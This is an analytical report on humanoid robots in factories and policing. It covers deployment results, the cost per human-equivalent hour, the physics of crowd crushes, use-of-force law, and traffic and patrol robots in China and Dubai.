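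Figure set three targets for the job. The robot had to complete a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, place all three metal parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and need no interventions. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure published no data on whether the robots met these targets, but Леви reports the accuracy and intervention targets as results.

At three parts per cycle, Figure's total of 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles. Over the 1,250 hours it reports, that averages about 150 seconds per cycle, far more than the 84 allowed. The hours may include time spent waiting for the line, so the robot could have been faster when it was working, but the totals don't show that it kept up.

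BMW is now testing the newer Figure 03 on a harder job at the same plant. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that Figure 03 works for four to five hours, then charges while another robot takes over. BMW gives no target for the number of robots. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration" and gives no speed or success rate.

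At ZhaoFeng, 15 Kuavo robots serve 15 workstations and handle more than ten types of part. When the robots arrived, they could not grip the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps. They take 35 to 40 seconds to complete a loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Because of oil, changing light and people walking past, the developers also had to keep adding data from the production line to keep the success rate above 98%.

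A thousand hours in a year is light use. If each of the 15 robots ran that long, it worked about four hours per working day. If the figure is the total for all 15, each worked about 67 hours that year. The 98% is therefore better evidence that the robots can do the job than that they can do it all day.

UBTech, another Chinese humanoid maker, is unusually open about the productivity of its Walker S2, which it puts at 30–50% of a human worker's. A person also has to change the robot's hands when it switches between some tasks. UBTech aims to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027, a target that Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, calls ambitious but not unrealistic. He thinks 80% could be enough for factories because robots don't take breaks or holidays.

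### Larger fleets are still plans

Two recent agreements involve a thousand robots or more, but neither shows that anyone has a working fleet of that size. GXO and the humanoid maker Apptronik plan to introduce up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The plan depends on trials that begin in 2027 and on the robots meeting agreed standards for productivity, safety and operation. The initial deployment would follow in late 2027.

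The British company Humanoid estimates that it will supply 1,000 to 2,000 robots to the car-parts maker Schaeffler by 2032. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* describes an initial rollout at two German factories from December 2026 to June 2027. One factory will use the robots to handle boxes, and the other will test operations at nearly full scale. The results should show whether the 2032 estimate is realistic.

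Near-term orders are more modest. Agility Robotics (2026) announced that GXO would use Digit at two more American warehouses from early 2027, starting with the older Digit 4. The farm-machinery company AGCO has agreed to a pilot, and three unnamed manufacturers are paying to evaluate the robot. GXO's decision to expand is better evidence of Digit's value than a new pilot, because the company had been using the robot since 2024.

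### How much help the robots need

A robot that works without anyone steering it may still depend on people. Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots rely on teleoperation in unusual cases. A Digit in a warehouse needs someone to set up its workflow, and every robot needs maintenance.

None of the companies whose robots are in the table seems to publish how many robots it runs per helper. DYNA reports zero interventions, but only for its 24-hour test. Figure counted interventions at BMW but hasn't released the result, and Xiaomi hasn't published a count either.

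The success rate gives a rough idea of how many robots one person could support. If a robot needs help k times an hour and each case takes m minutes, then one helper can support at most

60 / (k × m)

robots. At one operation every 76 seconds and 98% success, a robot fails about 0.95 times an hour. If every failure needs three minutes of a person's time, which is an assumption, one person can support at most 21 robots. With a success rate of 90%, as in Xiaomi's newer tasks, the limit falls to four.

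In practice, the limit is lower because robots don't fail at regular intervals. When two get stuck at once, one has to wait. A company can leave its helpers with spare time or accept more downtime, and either choice costs money. Remote help reduces walking between robots, but a remote helper can't pick up a part that has fallen under a machine.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A fair comparison with wages has to include the robot's speed. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work an average person does in one hour, and its cost is

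(robot + maintenance + human help) / speed

where the costs are per hour of robot operation and the speed is a fraction of a person's. All of the inputs in this example are assumptions:

1. A $60,000 robot works for 15,000 hours before its owner replaces it, which costs $4 an hour.
2. Maintenance costs $1.50 an hour.
3. A technician who costs $40 an hour looks after ten robots, which adds $4 an hour per robot.
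4. The robot works at 40% of human speed.

The robot costs $9.50 an hour to run, and $9.50 / 0.4 is about $24 per human-equivalent hour. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input | Assumed value | Total if the value halves | Total if the value doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40% of a person's | $47.50 | $11.88 |
| Price | $60,000 | $18.75 | $33.75 |
| Working life | 15,000 hours | $33.75 | $18.75 |
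| Robots per technician | 10 | $33.75 | $18.75 |
| Maintenance | $1.50 an hour | $21.88 | $27.50 |

Speed matters most because every other cost is divided by it, so doubling the speed saves more than halving the price. The number of robots one technician can look after could matter even more in practice, because nobody outside the companies knows it. If it were only two, the total would be almost $64.

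Entry-level workers at Schaeffler's factory in South Carolina earn $20 an hour, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. To match that wage, the robot in the example would have to work at 47.5% of human speed, or less if employers' taxes and benefits are included. UBTech's range of 30–50% is therefore close to the point where a cheap humanoid might pay for itself.

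But *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*, from Instrumental, which sells software to manufacturers, puts the Walker S2's price at about $180,000 rather than $60,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, the robot would cost about $44 per human-equivalent hour at 40% speed. At UBTech's target of 80%, it would cost about $22, still slightly more than the Schaeffler wage.

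The assumed working life of 15,000 hours may also be too long. A robot working 1,000 hours a year would take 15 years to reach it. Figure has already retired Figure 02, and its robots ran for only about 1,250 hours at BMW. If a $60,000 robot lasted 1,250 hours, the purchase price alone would come to $48 an hour. Later models may not go out of date as quickly as early ones, but a buyer today faces that risk.

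Leasing moves some of this risk to the supplier. Instrumental reports that UBTech leases the Walker S2 for $5,000 a month. That is about $8 an hour if the robot works 20 hours a day, every day, but about $28 if it works eight hours a day, 22 days a month. Ticong (2026) notes in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that long working days are useful only if the robot has enough to do.

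Agility claims that Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour at Schaeffler, where it takes about a minute to carry a 25-pound basket from a press to a conveyor belt. Agility hasn't disclosed the robot's price or how it calculated the range. The low end is below a $20 hourly wage, but the comparison holds only if Digit carries as many baskets per hour as a person. At half that pace, Digit would cost $20 to $50 for the work a person does in an hour.

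Failures can add a cost that the formula leaves out. A robot with Kuavo's cycle time makes about 96 attempts an hour, so a 2% failure rate means about two failures an hour. If each failure damages $2 of material, the failures cost as much as the $60,000 robot.

The formula also applies only where slow work is acceptable. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours does as much as a person does in eight. That is fine if boxes can wait overnight, but not on an assembly line that needs a part every 76 seconds. The factory would have to install several slow robots side by side, and it may not have room.

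AGIBOT, a Chinese humanoid maker, has proposed a measure close to human-equivalent hours. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, the measure multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. This would be better than counting robots sold if the benchmark is a person's normal output, but it doesn't measure profit. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that nobody has publicly shown that humanoids pay for themselves on a factory line.

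### When a specialised machine is better

A general-purpose robot has equipment that goes unused in any single job. A humanoid that only loads bearings still needs legs, balance control and a battery, while a fixed arm can use a stronger motor and plug into the wall. Fixed arms can complete a loading cycle in as little as ten seconds, compared with 35 to 40 for the Kuavo humanoid. Developers can also test a specialised machine more thoroughly because it has fewer situations to handle.

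A specialised machine can therefore be cheaper to use even if it costs more to buy. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000. At $400,000, with the example's other costs, it would cost about $32 an hour. Assuming it unloads boxes at 1.5 times human speed, it would cost about $21 per human-equivalent hour, less than the $60,000 humanoid would.

General-purpose robots have the advantage when the work keeps changing. City News Service explains that small and medium-sized manufacturers often switch products and must adapt fixed arms each time. Centrum.cz reports that rebuilding an existing car factory for conventional automation often costs more than the machines.

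Production volume largely decides which machine is cheaper. Suppose a fixed arm costs $5 an hour to run and loads 360 parts an hour, or about 1.4 cents per part. A humanoid that costs $9.50 an hour and loads 96 parts an hour costs about 10 cents per part. If installing the arm for a particular part costs $100,000 more than setting up the humanoid, the arm becomes cheaper overall after about 1.2 million parts. Under these assumed costs, a factory that makes only 60,000 parts might prefer the humanoid, even though it is slower.

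A general robot can also replace several specialised ones that would often be idle. If a workshop has five loading jobs that each take three hours a day, one or two mobile robots could move between them, instead of five fixed arms that stand still most of the time. ZhaoFeng is exploring schedules like this. It also expects to gain two to three hours of production a day by having robots do calibration work outside operating hours.

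This advantage depends on how cheaply the robot can learn the next job. If every new part takes thousands of practice grasps, or a person has to change the robot's hands, the owner is again paying to adapt a machine. Rivière and Denain conclude that conventional automation will outperform a robot trained on a single task if its skills don't transfer to other tasks.

They also describe a disagreement about how much manufacturing work is left for general robots. One view is that factories already use machines for most repetitive handling and people for most decisions, so better robot hands would be useful but not transformative. The other is that cheaper, more adaptable robots could bring automation to small companies that can't afford a custom production line. The ZhaoFeng project slightly supports the second view, since people there had still been loading machines by hand.

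Figure argues that fixed automation can't do the sorting job at BMW because the robot has to pull a heavy cart as well as place parts. An arm on a wheeled base could in principle do both, so the alternative to a fixed arm doesn't have to be a humanoid.

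## What controlling a crowd requires

A mistake in controlling a crowd can kill people, whereas a factory robot's mistake usually wastes time and may ruin a part. Whoever makes the mistake in a crowd may not see the result, because the worst pressure can build up many metres away, behind rows of people.

In *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, the engineer John Fruin (1993) separates crowd management from crowd control. Management means planning how people will gather and move, and supervising them while they do it. Control means restricting what a group does, for example with barriers, arrests or force, and it may be an unplanned reaction to a problem. Fruin thought simple management could prevent most major crowd disasters. Police at a large gathering usually both manage and control the crowd, so much of their work involves no force.

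### Eight tasks

| Task | Perception | Movement | Touch | Judgement | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Density, flow, people in distress | Reaching a good viewpoint | None | Are people on a fence attacking or escaping? | Correctable if someone notices in time |
| Communicating | Whether people heard and understood | Getting close enough to talk | Very little | What to say, to whom, and when to listen | A bad message can start a rush |
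| Directing movement | Free space further along the route | Standing at gates and junctions | A guiding hand | Which route has room, when to stop the inflow | Correctable until people are tightly packed |
| Holding a line | Pressure on the line, exits behind the crowd | Bracing, stepping together, opening a gap | Sustained force from many bodies | Whether to hold or give way | Opening the line helps, but crush injuries remain |
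| Moving people | Whether those in front can retreat | Slow, coordinated walking over litter | Limited pushing | Whether people have a way out and time to use it | Falls and crushing can be fatal |
| Detaining individuals | The right person, their hands and breathing | Getting through the crowd, lowering a person safely | Holding a struggling body with changing force | Grounds for arrest, resistance or panic | Police can release someone, but not reverse an injury |
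| Giving first aid | Consciousness, breathing, bleeding | Kneeling and carrying in a tight space | Finding injuries, compressing a chest | Whom to treat first | Nobody can recover lost minutes |
| Withdrawing | Own exits, colleagues, the crowd's reaction | Moving back together | Very little | Whether leaving calms people or abandons someone | Police can return, perhaps too late |

Officers often have to switch between these tasks within seconds. An officer holding a line may hear that someone can't breathe, open a gap, pull them out and start resuscitation. A machine that could only hold the line would need a person beside it to do the other tasks.

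Even observing a crowd is difficult. In 1991, nine people suffocated on a gymnasium staircase at the City University of New York. Fruin recounts that police in the street could have seen the stairs but did not know what was happening, because they had no contact with security staff inside. *Stampede or Crushing (Human)*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), reports that crush victims typically die upright and drop to the floor only after the pressure eases, so an observer looking for people on the ground would find them too late.

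Fruin (1984) warns in *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management* that communication can also make a dangerous situation worse if people misunderstand a message or feel threatened by it.

### How a crowd becomes dangerous

The most useful measure of crowding is the number of people per square metre. Fruin describes what people can do at different densities, from free movement to a complete loss of control. Two later studies measured very dense crowds from video. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, by Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, analyses the fatal crush during the Hajj pilgrimage at Mina, near Mecca, in January 2006. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four different years.

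| People per m² | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | People move fairly freely | Fruin |
| 1 | People have to ask others to let them pass | Fruin |
| 2 | People stand without touching but can't move freely | Fruin |
| 3.6 | People touch without meaning to | Fruin |
| 4 | Large groups start to sway together in Pamplona | Gu and colleagues |
| Above 5.4 | Dangerous forces may develop | Fruin |
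| Above 6 | Local flow at Mina drops to a third or less | Helbing and colleagues |
| 7 | Individuals lose control of their movement | Fruin |
| Above 10 | Highest local densities at Mina | Helbing and colleagues |

These safety limits are approximate, because people differ in size and a crowd is never evenly packed. As a rule of thumb, Helbing and colleagues put the highest local density at about twice the average, so a crowd that averages four people per square metre may have eight in places.

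At Mina, 45 minutes of video showed the crowd's movement breaking down in stages. Pilgrims walked smoothly towards the 44-metre-wide entrance of a bridge until 11:53, when stop-and-go waves began to travel back through the crowd. At 12:19 the movement became irregular. People were packed so tightly that the crowd carried them in directions they had not chosen, and some stumbled. The accident began about ten minutes later, in a flat and nearly open area.

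The drop in flow above six people per square metre helps explain why a crush can develop so quickly. If people keep arriving at the same rate while fewer get out, the density rises, which slows the flow further. Unlike cars in a traffic jam, which stop before they touch, people at Mina never came to a complete stop, so those behind kept compressing those in front.

Density alone did not show where the accident would start. Helbing and colleagues got a better warning from a quantity they call "pressure":

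pressure = density × variance of velocity

The variance measures how much people's velocities differ from the average. This "pressure" probably rises with the force on people's chests, but it is a different quantity. The irregular movement began when the pressure passed 0.02 per second squared. At seven people per square metre, speeds that typically differ by about 5 cm per second are enough to reach that value. Someone watching a screen could easily miss such small differences, but software can calculate the pressure.

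According to Fruin, nearly all crowd deaths result from compressive asphyxia, in which pressure on the chest stops a person from breathing. Steel railings bent in several disasters indicate forces above 4,500 newtons. In one experiment that Fruin cites, only five people pushing together produced 3,430 newtons, more than 50 times what would tip an average humanoid standing still. *Pressure modelling/analysis*, a page on crowd-safety specialist Keith Still's website, estimates that one person died about 15 seconds after a load of 6,227 newtons, and another after four to six minutes under 1,112 newtons. Rescuers therefore have a few minutes at most, and may be unable to reach the person.

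### Waves that nobody starts

In Pamplona, researchers had a rare chance to study very dense crowds without a disaster. More than 5,000 people gather there every July in a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. Gu and colleagues filmed them from balconies, used software to locate their heads, and measured the crowd's velocity across the square. The average density rose steadily to almost six people per square metre, with up to nine in places.

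When the average density passed about four people per square metre (4.0 ± 0.5), groups of several hundred people began to move together, each person following a roughly circular path that took about 18 seconds to complete. Nobody gave a signal, and people were trying to protect themselves rather than push. The groups could weigh more than ten tonnes. If ten tonnes of people moved at 0.25 m/s, stopping them within a second would take an average force of 2,500 newtons, even if nobody was pushing.

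The time each circular movement took depended on the space. After a security team divided the crowd in two, both halves swayed faster. A line of officers can therefore change how a dense crowd moves even when nobody breaks through it.

Helbing and colleagues had described the movement at Mina as "turbulence", with people displaced in random directions. Gu's team analysed video from the start of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, when there were about eight people per square metre, and found the same regular circles as in Pamplona. The team concluded that such movements are periodic rather than turbulent. This is convincing for Duisburg, but the team did not analyse the Mina recordings. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Its computer model links each person's body to their legs as they lose and regain balance, and produces similar circles lasting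 about 12 seconds.

Software can detect the swaying without tracking individuals, while people are still moving less than a body's width. This could give police time to reduce the inflow. But the swaying doesn't reliably predict a disaster. Gu and Guiselin, in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, say that nobody has ever reported an accident at the Pamplona event, although the crowd swayed every year. A system that raised the alarm whenever a crowd swayed would give many false warnings. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes that field studies are rare because the data are hard to collect, so it may take years to find out how often swaying leads to injury.

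### How blocking or pushing a crowd can kill

The Love Parade was a music festival on an old freight yard. Visitors entered and left through the same tunnel and ramp, which was 26 metres wide and 130 metres long. Twenty-one people died near the bottom of the ramp and more than 500 were injured, although the festival ground was not overcrowded and more than 3,000 police were on duty.

*Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) reconstructed the events from public videos and documents. Arriving visitors were jamming at the top of the ramp, so between 15:50 and about 16:00 the police began forming cordons to hold back the flow, in the western and eastern parts of the tunnel and across the middle of the ramp. The cordons also stopped people from leaving. By about 16:20 the tunnel cordons had given way under the pressure of waiting visitors, while the one on the ramp still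 held. People coming in from both sides met people trying to get out, and nobody could clear the space between them.

Police have little time to act in such a trap. That afternoon, between 450 and 750 people a minute had been arriving. If 600 a minute entered the ramp and none left, the density would rise by one person per square metre about every six minutes. If they all crowded into 500 square metres at one end, it would rise that much every 50 seconds.

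People started to climb a pole, a container and a narrow staircase to escape, though from a distance they could look like impatient visitors storming the festival. The police had a helicopter and cameras above the ramp, yet news of the danger took time to reach the people making decisions. Phone networks were overloaded, and the ramp had no working loudspeakers. The police had also changed shifts just as conditions were getting worse. Helbing and Mukerji blame the combination of these failures, not the cordons alone. They suggest that the police fell back on a method they knew from dealing with violent crowds.

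Pushing a dense crowd is dangerous for a related reason. When officers press on the front row, the people in it can step back only if the row behind them does too. People further back may not see the officers and may even be moving forward. If ten people in a line each added 100 newtons, the force on a person against a wall at the end could reach 1,000 newtons, almost as much as the smaller of the two fatal loads. Fruin describes police at a rock concert herding spectators into areas without exits.

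Opening a line is also unsafe if officers don't know where people will go. At Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield in 1989, police opened gates to relieve the pressure outside. Fans surged into enclosed terraces, and the crush there killed dozens. Whether officers should hold or open a line depends on the space on both sides of it, which an officer in the line usually can't see.

### How policing changes a crowd's behaviour

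The British social psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury argue that people in a crowd act on the norms of a group they feel part of, and that what the police do can change who belongs to that group. Nineteenth-century writers, most famously Gustave Le Bon, claimed instead that people in a crowd lose their reason and copy one another.

Suppose most people at a demonstration are peaceful and a few want a fight. The police see the whole crowd as dangerous and charge everyone. People who had little in common now share an experience of unfair treatment, and the few who were already fighting look to them more like defenders than troublemakers. More people feel justified in resisting and expect others to support them. The police take the resistance as proof that they were right about the crowd and use more force.

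Conversely, if officers talk to people, explain what they are doing and act only against those who are violent, the rest have less reason to join in and may even restrain the violent few themselves. Besides being polite, the police have to identify who is violent and help the others do what they came to do.

Stott and colleagues, including the Dutch police researcher Otto Adang, tested this account at the 2004 European football championship in Portugal and published the study in 2008 as *Tackling Football Hooliganism*. In the host cities, police mostly wore ordinary uniforms and mixed with fans, while riot units stayed nearby but out of sight. Observers recorded police and fan behaviour in a standard way, and the researchers surveyed England supporters. The host cities had little disorder, and the results suggested that this style of policing helped to isolate violent fans from the others.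 England fans did clash with police in the resort of Albufeira, where a different force was in charge and had not adopted this approach.

The contrast fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Nobody assigned police styles to towns at random, and a resort's bars late at night differ from a host city on match day. Some of the researchers had also advised the Portuguese police on their approach, so they had a stake in its success. Football supporters may react differently from political protesters, who can see the police as representing the government they oppose. The study is good evidence that a low-profile approach can work at a large event, but weaker evidence of how much of the calm that approach caused.

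Crowd psychology also applies to physical danger. Fruin found that so-called panic was usually a reasonable reaction to a real or perceived threat, and that people often helped each other. In Duisburg, visitors offered water to those screaming for their lives. Police who assume that a frightened crowd has gone mad may use force on people who need an exit.

### How many officers a cordon needs

Suppose police want to surround 10,000 people standing at four per square metre. The crowd fills 2,500 m², or a square with sides of 50 metres, so the line round it is 200 metres long. With one officer per metre in two ranks, the cordon needs 400 officers, before counting reliefs, arrest teams and reserves. For any number of people, N, at density ρ, the same assumptions give

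officers = 8 × √(N / ρ)

| People | People per m² | Length of cordon | Officers in two ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 200 m | 400 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 283 m | 566 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 400 m | 800 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 400 m | 800 |

At the same density, a crowd four times as large needs only twice as many officers to surround it. But a safer, more spread-out crowd needs a longer line. Of the cordons considered for 10,000 people, the 400-officer one is the smallest because it holds the crowd at the density where the Pamplona crowd began to sway.

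In a city, buildings often block some of the ways out, so police need to cordon only the gaps between them. If four streets, each 15 metres wide, lead out of a square, police could close it with 60 metres of cordon and 120 officers. They would still have to leave a way out. Still's report on the Love Parade, as summarised by Helbing and Mukerji, gives 82 people per metre of width per minute as the maximum acceptable flow. At that rate, 10,000 people would need about six minutes to leave through a 20-metre opening and about an hour through a two-metre one.

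Robots with two-hour batteries would need many replacements. If they filled all 400 places and each spent ten minutes walking to the line and ten minutes walking back, each would have 100 minutes in the line before its battery ran out. Keeping the line full would take about 490 robots with three-minute battery swaps, as on Atlas, or 840 if each robot had to charge for 90 minutes. In either case, one robot would have to replace another every 15 seconds on average, and each change could briefly open a gap.

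Human officers need relief too, but tired officers can stay another half hour in an emergency. A legged robot with an empty battery may collapse and become an obstacle on the ground, which Helbing and Mukerji warn can trigger falls in a dense crowd.

### What the law asks an officer to decide

The main international standards on police use of force are the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. They are not a treaty, but Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* says many of the key norms are widely regarded as binding international law. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) applies the same approach to weapons such as batons and tear gas. Its general principles include legality, necessity, proportionality, precaution and non-discrimination.

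Necessity means that officers may use force only if they need it for a lawful purpose, and then no more than they need. UN Human Rights allows less-lethal weapons only where milder measures have failed or would clearly fail. The officer has to judge whether a person who doesn't follow an order is refusing, hasn't heard, or can't move. At seven people per square metre, nobody can simply step back when ordered. The officer also has to keep checking whether force is still needed, because a grip that was necessary while someone was fighting is no longer necessary once they give up.

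Even necessary force must be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the threat or the lawful aim. The officer therefore has to predict how badly someone might be hurt before using force. A push that makes a healthy adult stumble on an open pavement could kill someone at the top of a staircase. In a crowd, the officer also has to predict the harm to people standing behind the person being pushed.

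Precaution applies before anyone uses force. Commanders have to plan the operation to make force less likely and injuries less severe, for example by keeping exits open and having medical help nearby. At the scene, officers need to know whether people have heard a warning and had time to act on it, and whether the way out is still open. If not, they may have to delay or withdraw.

Breaking a rule about assemblies doesn't by itself justify force against the people taking part. A teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) cites Principle 13, under which officers dispersing an unlawful but non-violent assembly must avoid force or, if that isn't practicable, use the minimum necessary. Amnesty International's *Good practice for law enforcement for policing demonstrations* says the police's task is to facilitate peaceful assemblies, not treat them as an enemy.

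If someone in a peaceful crowd throws a bottle, officers have to work out who threw it and whether that person is still dangerous. They also have to judge whether forcing their way through to make an arrest would hurt more people than waiting.

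## What police and security robots do today

Police robots rarely need to make such judgements, because they almost never touch anyone. They watch, give warnings, direct traffic, inspect dangerous places and carry equipment. When robots or drones have carried tear gas, people have decided where and when to release it.

### Directing traffic in Hangzhou

The best-documented police robot is the T2, made by the Chinese company SUPCON Information. It has a humanoid upper body on a four-wheeled base, stands 1.88 m tall and weighs 98 kg. Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 of them on duty on 1 May 2026.

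*Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, 2026) describes how a traffic robot responds when a rider stops an e-bike beyond the white line at a junction. Software recognises the violation in the camera image, and the robot asks the rider to move back, identifying them by the colour of their clothes. If the rider ignores three reminders, the system sends a record to a police warning centre. An officer there decides what to do (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). The robot has no gun and no power to arrest (The Standard, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026).

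The T2 also makes eight kinds of standard hand signal in time with the traffic lights, so its signals mostly repeat what the lights show. Neither SUPCON nor the police seem to claim that the robot can overrule the lights, as an officer can when a junction jams or an ambulance arrives.

The robots do this narrow job autonomously. A SUPCON manager told Reuters, in a report carried by Daily Maverick, that they move between preset positions at a junction without remote control, while police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the cameras and radar. 王 and 李 (2026) report in *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* that, until an upgrade in September, each robot could watch only one direction at a time and struggled to understand questions in traffic noise.

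Three counts of the robots' warnings have appeared:

| When (2026) | Warnings in Hangzhou | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June | Over 25,000 | People's Daily, which doesn't name who counted |
| August | Over 170,000 | SUPCON |
| September | Over 230,000 | Hangzhou traffic police |

Reuters could not verify SUPCON's figure, and the Hangzhou police did not respond to its questions. The police have since given the September figure to the local press (盛 and 李, 2026, *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*), but it is still the operator's own count.

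The 647.7 hours of service that People's Daily reported in its June figures come to only 43 hours for each robot, although the robots had started work eight weeks earlier. They are supposed to work more than nine hours a day, with a midday break for charging, according to *劝导交通违法23万余次 日均在岗9小时以上 杭州这位“交警”又有新技能了* (骆 and 李, 2026). At that rate, 15 robots would reach about 675 hours in five days, so the June figures may cover only the five-day May Day holiday. If they cover all eight weeks, the robots were idle for most of that time.

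The number of warnings doesn't show how many were correct or how many people obeyed. SUPCON claims that the robots recognise violations with over 95% accuracy. If 5% of the 230,000 warnings were mistaken, about 11,500 went to people who had broken no rule. A mistaken warning does little harm when the robot only asks someone to put on a helmet.

SUPCON also claims that the robots helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Showing that the robots caused the fall would require comparing these junctions with similar ones that had no robot. 骆 and 李 report that police workload at key junctions fell by 30–50% in peak hours, but don't explain how this was measured. A police officer told them that the time saved lets her colleagues drink some water, recover a little and concentrate on emergencies. The robots seem to give useful relief to officers,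 who still work at the junctions.

### How far traffic robots have spread

In August 2026, SUPCON had nearly 50 T2 robots in about eight cities in three provinces, and expected to have close to 200 by the end of the year. To reach 200, it would have had to deploy about 150 more in just over four months, three times its total so far. It doesn't seem to have published a later total, so there is no evidence that it did.

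Other companies make similar robots. In August, 赵 and 何 (2026) reported in *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* that more than 20 Chinese cities had traffic-police robots. Several of these projects are very small. Shanghai's pilot had two humanoids at junctions near an exhibition hall, according to 上海发布's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026). A pilot in the Wangcheng district of Changsha, which began in November, has one robot. It passes accidents and complicated disputes to officers, and the head of the company that makes it told 望城发布, in *交管机器人在望城街头“上岗”！* (2026), that it was there to help police, not replace them.

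A robot in Bantian, part of Shenzhen's Longgang district, comes closest to taking over an officer's post. Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026) reports that it has directed morning rush-hour traffic from a platform in the middle of a junction since 6 March 2026. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) adds that no traffic police are on site. But the junction also has traffic lights, which would control the vehicles without a robot or an officer. The local government says it may later use robots at alcohol checkpoints and for the first response to accidents.

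### Robots at large events

Traffic robots have also worked near crowds. At the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026, which had about 36,000 runners, humanoids made by DEEP Robotics patrolled at four points around a sports centre. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) lists their tasks as watching junctions, patrolling, warning people about violations and answering questions. The company said the robots would help cover blind spots in the security system, but the article gives no results, such as how many problems the robots spotted before an officer did.

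T2 robots had already stood beside officers at a half marathon in March. *杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安* (王, 郑 and 李, 2026) reports that police opened temporary passages in the gaps between groups of runners so pedestrians could cross the course. Someone has to judge when a gap is long enough and stop the last pedestrians in time, but it isn't clear that the robots did any of this. 赵 and 何 describe guiding crowds at large events as a future use.

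### Patrol robots in China

In July 2026, police in Bantian opened what they call a robot police station. *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同* (解 and 全, 2026) lists humanoids, wheeled robots, quadrupeds, drones and driverless patrol vehicles among its equipment. These patrol, look for unusual behaviour, help search for missing people and let the public call for help by pressing a button. Drones fly set routes overhead at the same time. People still run the station, where commanders watch the video on a large screen and send out orders. The police haven't published how many machines it has or what they have achieved. The list of tasks also includes responding to emergencies, but gives no example of what a robot would do in one. According to NDTV Profit (2026), the authorities intend the robots to assist officers and take over repetitive work.

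Other cities have reported small deployments. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2025) reported five robots in Chengdu's Tianfu Square, which has up to 100,000 visitors a day. They worked in pairs, rotated every two to three hours, and sent video and alerts to command centres for officers nearby. City News Service's *Shanghai deploys robot dogs, drones for city patrols* (2025) reports that Shanghai's Baoshan District tested six robot dogs along with drones. They looked for problems such as illegal parking and dumped rubbish, and a control system alerted security staff or police.

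Nanjing has eight driverless security patrol cars on public roads. 观点新媒体's *南京城建集团旗下智慧交通公司推进无人AI巡逻车落地* (2026) reports the operator's claim that these cars and a ninth vehicle, which checks for gas leaks, have completed 9,984 hours of testing and driven 149,760 km. That is exactly 15 km per hour, so the operator probably multiplied the hours by an assumed speed instead of adding up recorded distances.

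Officials in a Beijing development zone claim that a round-the-clock fleet of patrol vehicles and robot dogs has tripled efficiency. Global Times' *Beijing’s BDA launches next-generation intelligent patrol system* quotes the claim but doesn't explain what "efficiency" means. The robot dogs can carry bomb disposal tools, and their batteries last four hours, twice the working time Rivière and Denain give for the best quadrupeds.

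Humanoids on foot patrol have so far served mostly as publicity. Guangzhou police took one to a park in May 2026, where it performed martial arts moves and warned people about fraud. The local station calls the robot its "publicity officer", according to Atlas News' *L008-CHINA ROBOTS AGENTES DE POLICÍA* (2026). Another humanoid, the 75 kg T800, joined special police on patrol in Shenzhen. Liu reports in *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* that it can run and do spinning kicks. Such kicks don't show that the robot can hold a person without hurting them.

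Private security companies also use patrol robots. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the manager of a property company in Shenzhen says a robot dog has cut the company's human night patrols by four hours. The robot costs more than 300,000 yuan. If it saves four hours every night, and we assume a guard costs 30 yuan an hour, it saves about 44,000 yuan a year and takes almost seven years to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

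### Patrol robots in other countries

Dubai Police showed an upgraded driverless patrol vehicle at a police conference in 2026. Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle uses facial recognition to find wanted people and also looks for knives, fights and thefts. When it detects something, it alerts the operations room, and officers respond. The article doesn't give the number of vehicles in service or an error rate.

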